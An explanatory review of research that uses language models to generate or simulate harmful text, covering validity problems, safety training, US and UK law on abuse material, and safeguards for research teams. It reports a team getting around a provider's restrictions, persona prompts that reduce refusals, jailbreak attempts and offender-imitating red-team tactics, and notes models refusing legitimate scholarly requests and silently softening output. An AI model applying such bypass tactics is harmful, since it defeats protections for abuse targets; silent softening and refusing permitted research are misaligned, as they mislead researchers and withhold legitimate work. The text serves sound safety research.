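# Generating and simulating harmful material with language models for research: safeguards and validity

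## What these studies do and the terms they use

Researchers who study online abuse, suicide risk, grooming and fraud now often use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the harmful text they need. They use the text to train and test software that detects abuse, to check how chatbots treat users in danger, and to study people and communities that nobody could ethically experiment on. In this field, harmful material is text that can injure, degrade, exploit or endanger people if someone reads it, believes it or acts on it. Synthetic data is model-written text used as research data in place of text written by people.

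*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared cyberbullying group chats written by three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-2 and Meta's Llama 3.3) with chats that teenagers had produced in a role-play exercise. Each chat started from one of four situations, such as a shy boy inviting classmates to his ballet performance, and every participant played a victim, a bully or a supporter of one or the other. Three raters read 20-message snippets without knowing which were synthetic. They saw bullying in every snippet from the teenagers, Grok and Llama, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o. The teenage bullies used 8.73 profane words per hundred, Grok's bullies used 37.64, and GPT-4o's used far fewer than the teenagers.

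One model toned the abuse down and another exaggerated it. The raters still judged the behaviour of Grok's characters more plausible than that of the teenagers' characters (4.71 against 4.51 out of 5), so a chat can seem realistic to an expert even when a count of its words shows it is far off. The human conversations used for comparison are also limited, because there are only ten, all acted, and we don't know how closely teenagers playing bullies write like real bullies.

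### Four uses

Researchers most commonly generate abusive text to train detectors, which are classifiers that label text as harmful or not. Detectors learn from labelled examples, but the examples collected from real platforms cover some target groups far more than others. In HateXplain, a widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, three target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled cases and the ten rarest groups together for 2.7%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill such gaps in *PersonaHate*. They combined 2,285 speaker profiles with 34 identity groups, prompted eight models with the combinations, and kept 791,283 usable texts, from which they drew a balanced training set of 67,452. Further training on that set raised a small Llama model's average F1 score on four outside tests from 70.7 to 78.4. F1 combines the share of hateful texts a detector catches with the share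 of its alarms that are correct. Three of the four tests consist of human-written posts, which makes the gain more convincing. The team does not offer the set as a replacement for human-written benchmarks.

Researchers can also use generated text to test an existing detector or other safety measure. HateBenchSet, an earlier collection of 7,838 model-written texts, covers the same 34 groups far more evenly than HateXplain covers its own. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 92.8 on HateBenchSet's texts about Christians and 63.5 on those about straight people, a gap that an uneven collection could easily hide. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users and reports results for models from four large providers. One model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores text in place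 of a human annotator) scores the conversation against a rubric that clinicians helped write.

The suicidal user in that test is a simulated user, which is a model instructed to write as a particular kind of person. Simulating individuals has become a use in its own right, and the simulation can be weaker than the scoring of the test built on it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 VERA-MH conversations based on ten user profiles. They agreed well with one another on whether the chatbots behaved safely (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the LLM judge agreed well with their consensus (0.81). The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings, both for realism and for whether they conveyed the intended level of suicide risk.

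Other teams simulate offenders along with their targets. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one chatbot to write as an online groomer and another to write as a teenager, to develop a tool for preventive education without involving a minor. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations between a scammer and a target, and lets members of the public coach the target.

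The fourth use is to simulate a whole community. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum from the Reddit-like site Voat, with a language model writing as the users. They ran the 30-day simulation thirty times. They chose an uncensored model because ordinary ones tend towards politeness and consensus. The numbers of users and opening posts resembled the real forum's, and the topics matched almost completely. But opening posts were much more toxic than the real ones, and comments were less toxic. A simulated community can also include human participants. *Attention* (2026) used an Instagram-like feed with a model-played bully to study why young adults do not speak up against cyberbullying.

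### How a model writes, and what safety training changes

A language model computes how likely each possible next token is to follow a given text. A token is a word or part of a word. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce a different text each time.

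The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the program predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, whenever it predicts badly. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and reproduces the abuse in its training data. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and on human judgements about which of several answers is better. Safety training is the part of this later training that makes a model decline harmful requests or tone down its answers to them. It makes the abusive patterns less probable but does not delete them. Barolo notes two side effects that matter to researchers. Models sometimes refuse legitimate scholarly requests about sensitive subjects, and simulated social-media debates drift towards an agreement that real ones seldom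 reach.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to produce what the user asked for. Many refusals are explicit, but others discuss hate speech in general without producing any. Zhang and colleagues ran a second filter to find these evasions, and it caught a further 8.6% of outputs.

Softening is harder to see because the model complies but, without saying so, writes something milder than the request specified. People notice it when they compare the text with the request or with human writing. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the mildness of GPT-4o's simulated bullies to safety training. That is plausible, but they compared models from different companies rather than one model with and without the training.

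Counting refusals does not show whether a model softened its answers. In the *PersonaHate* data, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave usable answers to similar shares of the same requests (70.5% and 67.1%). But the judges labelled only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as hateful, compared with 17.5% of Qwen's. Half of the requests asked for favourable views, which lowers both percentages of hateful answers. GPT-4o-mini may have refused the worst requests or answered them blandly; the totals are consistent with either.

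Bypassing safeguards, often called jailbreaking, means getting a model to comply with requests that its safety training would normally make it refuse. Attackers and some researchers do this. OpenAI's systems flagged the scam conversations that Hoffman and colleagues were generating, and the company restricted the team's access. The team got around many of the restrictions, said it was concerning that they could, and hoped that future updates would prevent it.

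OpenAI could step in because the team was using a hosted model, which the provider runs and users access over the internet under the provider's terms. The provider can inspect requests, cut off an account, or change the model halfway through a study. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. An and colleagues used one to simulate both the groomer and the teenager. A team with an open-weight model can rerun the same model years later, but no provider sees the output, so any oversight has to come from the team. Open-weight models can also have safety training. Qwen, which is open-weight, left slightly more requests without a usable answer than the hosted GPT-4o-mini did.

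### What can go wrong with the findings

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A detector that only counts swear words, for example, would do very well on Grok's bullying chats but miss a politely worded threat, because its score would measure profanity rather than abuse.

External validity is whether a finding holds outside the study, for real people and real text. Llama Guard 3 scored 85.3 on the model-written HateBenchSet and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of real social media comments. Labelling may explain part of the drop, since the second collection grades severity on a continuous scale that researchers have to split in two before they can compare. Even so, the first score alone would have led readers to expect too much of the classifier. A simulation can also match reality in one respect and not in another, as the misplaced hostility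 on the simulated Voat forum showed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which puts synthetic surveys through eleven tests, found that they can have a convincing average or a richer set of profiles and still fail seriously in other respects.

Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the quality being studied. For example, if the heaviest drinkers are the most likely to skip a questionnaire about drinking, the measured average will be too low. Refusals can bias a collection of generated abuse in the same way. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave usable answers to 12.3% of the requests that Zhang and colleagues sent, while Llama 3.1 gave usable answers to 99.2%. If a model refuses the worst requests most often, the worst abuse will be underrepresented in the collection.

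### A test of 3,000 requests

Suppose a university team wants to test a detector of abusive private messages. Real ones are hard to get because they are in private inboxes, and the recipients may not want strangers to read them. There is also less research to draw on. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content and found online harassment less explored than toxic language such as slurs and profanity. So the team decides to use synthetic data. It plans 1,000 generation requests at each of three severity levels (mild, moderate and severe) and wants to know what share of the abusive messages the detector catches at each level.

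The plan fixes the number of requests, but the model will refuse some of them, so the number of messages will differ. Other requests will produce something milder than the team asked for, and most readers might call a text labeled "severe" moderate. Until a person or an LLM judge has read the reply, the severity label describes only the request. If the detector catches nearly everything in the severe group, the team cannot yet tell whether it can detect severe abuse or only whatever the model produced when asked for it.

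The obvious remedies conflict. The team could forbid the most dangerous content or use proxy content, which is lawful or milder material studied in place of material that researchers may not make. In many countries, the law bars researchers, like everyone else, from making some material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Such limits protect the people who must read the messages and anyone a leak might reach, but they can also remove what the team set out to study. The team could instead seek realism with a less restricted model, but it would then have up to a thousand severe messages ready to send and a working method for making more. The best version in *StagePilot* reached the final stage of grooming more often than the alternatives did, while at least 70% of the simulated teenager's replies stayed positive or neutral. That makes it a more lifelike teaching tool, but it is also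 roughly what an offender would want.

Accepting more risk does not necessarily make the output more realistic. The bullies Grok wrote swore four times as much as the teenagers, and the uncensored model simulating the Voat forum was hostile in places where the real users had not been. A team that loosens the limits still has to check the output against human writing.

Some safeguards, however, do not reduce validity. Bentley and colleagues let only the clinician raters and study staff see the simulated conversations during the rating, and the raters had access to mental-health support. Neither measure changed the text they rated. The team with the 3,000 requests can likewise encrypt its files, keep reading shifts short, and choose gated release, which means sharing data or code only with people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Outsiders who want to verify the result will wait a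 little longer for the messages, but the detector's score on them will stay the same.

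## Deciding whether to generate harmful material

Encryption and gated release protect people from harmful text that already exists. A team can avoid most of the danger by not producing the text, so it needs a good reason to produce it. Researchers usually argue that real material is scarce, private or traumatic to collect, that using generated material spares victims and annotators, and that the work leads to better detectors or safer chatbots.

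### The case for generation

Hate speech is generally plentiful. To build the speaker profiles for *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues went through three and a half years of posts from 4chan's politics board, kept only long ones that a classifier scored as strong attacks on identity groups, and still had enough for 305,616 profiles. They lacked text about particular groups and new topics. The ethics statement in *GRAID* (2025), which describes a system for generating training data for harm detectors, cites "data scarcity" in general. To justify generation convincingly, researchers would need to name the missing group or situation. Scarcity is easier to show for private abuse, because the messages are in victims' inboxes.

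Real text can also be plentiful but unsuitable. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used synthetic text partly because the tested models might have been trained on the real posts. As a check, the researchers had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts. OpenAI's moderation classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and tests on those 184 pairs showed no significant difference between real and synthetic text. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the team had dropped the 16 rewrites that the classifier no longer flagged, which are the cases where the substitution failed. The method also needs real posts to start from.

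Generating harmful material spares victims from having to share or relive their experiences, but it spares annotators only if someone or something else reads the output. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study behind HateBenchSet and produced 16,524 outputs. These were too many to label by hand, so they used an LLM judge and checked it by reading 900 texts themselves. The judge disagreed with them on 12.4% of those texts. It spared the team from reading thousands of hateful texts, but it was less accurate for some groups than for others. On the original HateBenchSet, which has human labels, its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people.

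The evidence that synthetic harmful text improves protective systems is mixed. *PersonaHate* improved several detectors, and *ToxiGAN* (2026), which uses a language model to guide a separate text generator, often matched or beat extra human-labelled examples when real data were scarce. By contrast, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite abusive text politely and found that those trained on synthetic abuse performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human-written abuse. The synthetic texts repeated a small set of insults, and a rewriting model may need more variety than a detector does. *ToxiGAN* also added synthetic text to real data, whereas Pletenev and colleagues used it as a replacement. The case is therefore stronger for filling gaps in human text than for replacing it, and any protection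 also depends on platforms using the improved detectors.

Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, call it untenable for researchers to avoid harmful text altogether, since such text is already in many datasets and in the world. This is a good reason to study existing abuse, but a weaker reason to generate more.

### What a study adds to a public model

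Zhang and colleagues argue that because the models behind *PersonaHate* were already public, their pipeline did not introduce the ability to generate hate speech. They concede that combining the steps into a scalable pipeline may add some risk of misuse, but they do not estimate how much.

The argument that research is acceptable because the model is already public is about marginal risk, meaning the risk that something adds to what exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for making such an argument about open-weight models: naming the threat and who would carry it out, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of added risk, considering how easily defenders could respond, and stating the uncertainties. Pointing out that a model is public covers only part of the second step. Six of the seven misuse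 analyses the paper examined were incomplete.

It also matters whether the public model will produce the material. In the replication by Becker and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS wrote no hateful texts, even when the team tried to bypass their safeguards. Mistral-Instruct, an older and smaller open-weight model, wrote 1,253 in reply to 1,836 requests, half of which asked for neutral or positive statements. So Zhang and colleagues are right that anyone who wants a hateful paragraph can get one without their help, though a study can still add something beyond that ability.

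A collection of generated hate speech gives someone who wants to misuse it both volume and curation. The curation is more useful, because anyone who can already run a pipeline can produce as much text as they like. Models asked for hate speech also return a lot of harmless text, so much of the labour is in sorting, and a sorted collection comes with its targets labelled. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), which presents a synthetic collection of Portuguese abuse aimed at minorities, warns that such data could also train models to produce hate speech.

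A study may also produce prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that their persona prompts made models refuse less often, and they promise to sanitise the prompt templates where necessary. Providers can update hosted models to block such prompts. When Becker and colleagues retried two published ways around the safeguards, neither still worked on GPT-4 and only one worked on GPT-3.5. But developers can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

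Studies also reveal what detectors miss. In a *PersonaHate* test on six newer topics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 5% or less of the hateful posts on four of them. That result could help its developers improve it, but it could also help an abuser choose a topic. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps defenders most when a good fix exists and is easy to distribute, as with a software patch. Detectors meet these conditions fairly well, since one company can retrain a model for all its users, and Zhang and colleagues improved three detectors on those same topics with just 540 generated texts. But fixes can be slow. Becker and colleagues found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust against deliberate evasion than its predecessor.

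Researchers sometimes also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision and ask what choice one would want the whole field to make. They do consider what attackers could discover on their own. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to invent it.

How much risk harmful material appears to add depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal where a release repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, but warns that a comparison made at release may not hold later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every unsafe model in circulation, because each bad release would then excuse the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk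 Management* (2026) describes the result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises although each step looks small. All three papers concern whole AI models, which are a much larger matter than a few thousand messages, but the same reasoning applies. A team may fairly consider what an abuser can already do, but it should not treat other researchers' careless releases as permission.

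### Whom artificial text can harm

The claim that artificial material harms no one is best known from arguments about abuse images. In RC Trust's *Artificial does not mean harmless*, the social psychologist Jessica Szczuka links this claim to moral disengagement, in which people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Some image models were trained on datasets that contained real abuse material, and offenders alter photographs of real children. Szczuka also thinks there is too little evidence to tell whether artificial material prevents offences or encourages them.

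Text can harm the group it describes even if it harms no individual. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people with specified personality traits. When the researchers raised "psychoticism", several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary characters. A team that asked such a model for disturbed or hostile users could build a prejudice into its data without requesting it. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which simulated members of a group behave the same way in every situation, although real people do not. Stereotypes can cause harm even if the data is kept in a locked file, because the data will be used to train or test other systems, and a detector that has learned a caricature of a group will misclassify that group's real messages.

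Synthetic text can involve real individuals too. Each of the 4chan-based profiles in *PersonaHate* is a guess about the person who wrote a real post. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which generates harmful content from personas to test detectors, also involved real people, whose Reddit usernames it replaced with pseudonyms. A request can also name a public figure. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, so an "invented" threat may contain a real victim's name or a message that somebody once received. Researchers can search the output for names, addresses and phone numbers, but they will not recognise every copied sentence.

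Repeated exposure to harmful text can also traumatise the people who label, clean or analyse it, as Kirk and colleagues describe, and it makes little difference to them that a machine wrote it.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below puts the options that create the least harmful material first.

1. Write down the question, and what somebody would do differently depending on the answer.
2. Look for existing data that would answer it.
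3. Ask experts to write a few short examples, known as vignettes.
4. Look for proxy content.
5. If none of these is enough, work out the smallest generated sample that is.
6. Estimate the benefit and the added risk, separately for making the material and for each way of sharing it.
7. Set a condition for stopping before sending the first request.

A proxy has to share the feature that matters to the research question. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing pictures of children from an image model's training data would stop people from making abuse images with it. As a proxy, they tested whether the filtered models could produce a child wearing glasses, because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a child is. At most twelve prompts were needed for a 95% chance of success,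 which is strong evidence that the filter fails at its immediate task of keeping children out of the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that abuse images are more complex and that they cannot confirm how well the proxy represents them, because that would require making the images.

Researchers usually give sample size too little thought. In one *PersonaHate* experiment, a detector trained on 10,000 texts had an average F1 of about 76, and training on the full set, nearly seven times as large, raised that only to 77.6. A team that could answer its question with a slightly weaker detector could have stopped generating texts much earlier.

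Suppose, in the case of the university team with its 3,000 requests, that a platform has said it will adjust the detector if the detector catches too few of the severe messages. Existing collections help somewhat. Measuring Hate Speech grades severity, but its 39,565 comments are public, whereas a private threat may depend on what the sender knows about the recipient. Proxy content can't replace the severe messages because the team is studying severity itself.

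A small set of vignettes can be enough to answer the question. Suppose helpline workers write 40 severe messages and the detector misses 20. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the detector probably misses at least a third of messages like these. That is enough for the platform, and the team can stop. If the detector catches 38 of the 40, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, and a larger sample would be useful.

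The usual formula for the size of that sample is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e², where p is the share the detector catches and e is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. Setting p to 0.5, which requires the largest sample, and e to 0.05 gives 385 messages. Generating another 615 severe messages, for a total of 1,000, would narrow the margin only from 5 percentage points to 3.1. The formula applies only if the messages are independent. If the model keeps repeating the same insults, the true margin is wider, and the team needs more varied situations rather than more messages. The team can write and debug its code on harmless dummy text, as Kirk and colleagues advise, so that nobody reads the real messages before they have to.

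The benefit is real because the platform has promised to act. A man who harasses his former partner has more information about her than any model does, so 385 generic messages would help him little. The severe messages that the detector missed, and the prompts that produced them, would help him more. The team can therefore justify generating the messages but not publishing all of them, and it shares the missed messages only with the platform.

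The team stops at 385 usable messages per severity level. It sends 50 severe requests as a pilot, and if readers rate most of the replies as less than severe, it goes back to the helpline workers. Switching to a less restricted model would require a new decision and a new risk estimate. If a real person's details turn up, the team stops generating messages until it knows where the details came from.

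### A case where the answer is no

Websites that host image models also host small add-on files that specialise a model in one kind of picture. A host may need to know whether a new add-on specialises in CSAM. In the United States and elsewhere, the host can't lawfully find out by running the add-on and looking at the output, because even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal, whatever the motive. This rules out the test before anyone weighs benefit against risk, although the benefit could be very large. The US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before.

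In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) describe another way to check whether an add-on to an image model is harmful. They feed random noise into the model with the add-on attached and record the model's internal activity without turning it into an image. They then train a classifier on these recordings to tell harmful add-ons from harmless ones. The method reliably detected add-ons for CSAM, which the researchers accessed through authorised bodies. It shows only whether someone trained a particular file on abuse material, which may be less than the host wants to know. Two files that each pass the check might still produce abuse images when a user combines them.

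## Material the law forbids and how to study it without making it

A website that hosts image models can't legally try to generate CSAM to test an add-on, because the offence depends on what people do, whatever their reasons. Criminal lawyers distinguish intention (what somebody means to do) from motive (why they do it). In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a US federal appeals case about AI-generated images, prosecutors accuse a man of "knowingly" producing sexual images of children. A researcher who requests such an image to test a model also acts knowingly. A good reason may persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case or a judge to pass a lighter sentence, but it is a defence only where the law makes it one.

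### What US law allows

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) set out what different groups in the United States may do with CSAM. Members of the public, including most researchers, may not possess it, train a model on it or generate it. AI companies face nearly the same limits, with a few narrow exceptions for material they find on their own platforms. Reporting hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, may hold the material and train detectors on it. But they may not generate it, so they can't test what a model can produce. Only law enforcement agencies may do that, and Kale and colleagues warn that these agencies may lack the money or expertise.

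Federal law defines child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM, as a "visual depiction", so a story or chat log written by a language model falls outside the definition. The text may still be obscene, because the Supreme Court's test covers any work that "depicts or describes" sexual conduct, if it also appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value when taken as a whole. A researcher could argue that the text has scientific value, but only after prosecutors have brought a charge. It is also unclear whether a file of generated abuse scenes has scientific value merely because the study that uses it does.

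The *Anderegg* ruling may seem to give researchers some legal room. According to the government, Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic images, and sent some to a minor. A lower court dismissed the charge of possessing the images, and the Seventh Circuit agreed on 25 August 2026. It based its decision on two Supreme Court precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court rejected much the same arguments for banning virtual images that the government made in *Anderegg*. States may still ban the possession of images of real children, even at home, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real children. The judges had concerns about applying such old precedents to today's image models, but held that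 only the Supreme Court could change them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

The ruling gives a research team almost no protection. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending them to a minor, still stand, and anyone who possesses an image they generated has also produced it. The ruling covers possession in the home, which doesn't include a university server. And a team that uses a model with unknown training data can't be sure that the output resembles no real child.

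### The case for a safe harbour

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a proposal by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow statute that lets AI companies red-team their models for CSAM, which means attacking the models as an offender would to find their weaknesses. When Mithani wrote, in September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who did this. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

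The uncertainty also discourages testing that may well be lawful. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM, a delay that offenders don't face.

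The executive branch could act without Congress. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did in 2022 for security researchers who might have faced charges under the federal computer-crime law, or a president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it at any time, perhaps while a team still held material it had made under the promise. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work at scale.

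The main worry is that an offender could pose as a safety tester and use the exemption as cover for making CSAM. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, though not a dishonest employee. It would also exclude independent academics, who have less reason than the company's own staff to keep an embarrassing result quiet. Kale and colleagues instead call for vetted institutions to carry out secure evaluations of limited scope. A university could qualify under that wording if someone vetted it. The rules would also need to cover the material itself, such as who may see the output and when testers must destroy it, because checking a tester's identity does not prevent leaks.

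Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress object for a different reason. They see legal protection for red teaming as a favour to large technology companies, which they would rather punish. A safe harbour would reduce those companies' legal risk, but the children whom a model's users might otherwise target benefit most when the model is safer. Congress could also protect testers without excusing a company that releases a dangerous model.

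### The UK's new offence and its power to authorise testing

The United Kingdom so far has only a legislative framework for authorised testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines an image-generator as a "thing", which includes a program, a service or information in electronic form, that somebody has made or adapted to create abuse images or to make them easier to create. An ordinary image model does not seem to qualify merely because somebody could misuse it, but an add-on trained on abuse images plainly does. A researcher who built such an add-on to test a detector would therefore be committing the offence unless a defence applied. The definition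 could also affect people who work only with text. A collection of prompts written to make an image model produce abuse images is information in electronic form, and it makes the images easier to create. A language model trained to write such prompts arguably also makes them easier to create.

The Act includes several defences. One protects people who received the generator unsolicited and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another protects those who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Others cover the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The most promising defence for a researcher covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Somebody developing a detector could argue that it applies to their work, but they would have to prove it as a defendant, and the Act does not mention research. Parliament also allowed ministers to create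 a testing defence for this offence, which suggests that it did not think the existing defences were enough for testers.

Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create that defence by making regulations that protect people the government has authorised to test technology. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, allow the government to suspend or withdraw permission, and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under the section by early December 2026. Until they do, nobody is protected, so a team that hopes to rely on the defence should first check whether regulations have been made.

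Authorisation deals with impostors better than an exemption based on employment does, because the government decides in advance who may test and can later withdraw permission. It could also include universities. However, testers may investigate only whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. That covers testing whether a model will write a guide to abuse, but probably not generating a thousand such guides to train a detector.

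The table compares five UK offences by what they cover, whether they were in force in August 2026, and whether ministers can create a testing defence for them.

| Offence | What it covers | In force in August 2026? | Testing defence possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for child sexual abuse images | Tools for making images | No | Yes |
| Possessing advice on sexually abusing children | Text or any other record | Yes, except in Scotland | Yes |
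| Possessing advice on creating child sexual abuse images | Text or any other record | No | Yes |
| Making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | Tools for making images | Yes | No |
| Possessing information useful to terrorists | Text or any other record | Yes | No |

The most important of these for research with language models is the offence of possessing advice on sexually abusing children. It has existed in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2015 and covers advice on offences such as meeting a child after grooming and sending a child sexual messages. A model's advice on how to groom a child can therefore be illegal to keep, even without an image. The 2026 Act extends the offence to advice on creating abuse images and adds a Scottish version with a maximum sentence of three years, but neither change was in force in August.

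Anyone with a "legitimate reason" for having the advice has a defence, which should suit researchers better than the defences for image-generators, though they would still have to prove the reason. What counts as advice is also unclear. A simulated grooming conversation shows how an offender might behave without telling anyone what to do. The instructions a team writes for the model, which explain stage by stage how the offender should proceed, look much more like advice. A team could therefore be at greater risk from its prompts than from the dialogues they produce, and it should show both to a lawyer.

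The rules on fake intimate images of adults cause a similar difficulty. Making or supplying a tool for producing these images has been an offence since 29 June 2026, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence. A developer has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Researchers can also test such tools lawfully on pictures of adult volunteers who consent, but children can't give that consent.

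Terrorism law can make it a crime to possess text, such as a set of instructions. But the Terrorism Act 2000 gives academic research as an example of a reasonable excuse, so a scholar of extremist manuals has a defence that somebody studying CSAM lacks. The new testing defence does not cover terrorism offences, although ministers can add to the list of offences it covers.

### Testing with lawful substitutes

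Without authorisation, testers have to use proxies or do no testing. The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, explains in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that proxies can be behaviour and scenarios as well as content. Testers can also imitate offenders by varying the language, spreading a request over several turns, or combining text with pictures. Child protection specialists and lawyers help them decide which risks they can test directly and which need a proxy.

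Lawful proxies work well for testing safeguards. If a filter catches a forbidden kind of request in English but misses a lawful equivalent in another language, the company can find and fix the fault without producing anything illegal. Proxies are less useful for learning what a model could produce if the safeguards failed, and the Tech Coalition acknowledges that the legal limits restrict what testing can reveal.

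Kale and colleagues used proxies to study concept fusion, in which a model combines concepts that appear only separately in its training data. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none showing both. Given enough training pictures, the models could generate blonde people with glasses. Creţu and colleagues had found something similar when they tested whether filtered models could still show a child wearing glasses. Both results suggest that removing every example of CSAM from the training data may not prevent a model from producing it, because the model may combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography.

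Neither experiment shows how easily a model would make that combination, but a proxy test can show that a safeguard is weak more convincingly than it can show that a safeguard is sufficient. If a model readily combines harmless concepts, keeping concepts apart in the training data does not guarantee that a model cannot combine them. If a model had failed to combine hair and glasses, that would have been poor evidence of safety, because the model might have seen far more pictures of the concepts in the forbidden combination.

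The university team with the 3,000 requests might also want to know whether its detector would catch sexual messages to teenagers. Instead of generating such messages, it could use ones in which an adult pressures another adult for sexual pictures, with the flattery and demands for secrecy that occur in grooming. If the detector misses most of these, it probably relies on explicit words and is likely to miss the same tactics when the target is fourteen. If it catches them all, the team learns less, because messages to a child may be much milder at first, and a compliment that is innocent from a classmate can be alarming from a forty-year-old stranger. The team should report the result as the detector's performance on pressure between adults.

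### Accidents and failure counts

A test built from lawful prompts can still produce an illegal image. The Tech Coalition advises companies to settle their procedures and reporting routes before testing, because if a test produces illegal child abuse content, they must report it to NCMEC or the relevant authority. The coalition's standard template for reporting AI-generated material to NCMEC lets a company state that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim in the usual sense, so that NCMEC and the police can deal with urgent reports first.

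Universities may have different reporting duties from companies, so before sending a model the first request, a research team should ask its lawyers whom it must tell if the model produces an illegal image and what it must do with the file. Keeping the image could be illegal possession, but deleting it could destroy evidence. A researcher who finds such an image should stop the run and tell the person in charge, without sending the image to colleagues for a second opinion.

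When companies publish test results, readers can easily misinterpret the number of failures. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. A company may also find more failures this year than last because it tested more, tried new kinds of attack or improved its detection methods.

Failure rates per attempt are not comparable between tests that choose their prompts differently. Human experts look for weak points and keep working on any they find, so a model's failure rate against them is a poor guide to what ordinary users will meet. Automated tests can send far more prompts and so measure the failure rate more precisely, but they may miss an attack that nobody has thought of. A model that fails 2% of the time against experts may be safer than one that fails 1% of the time against an old list of prompts.

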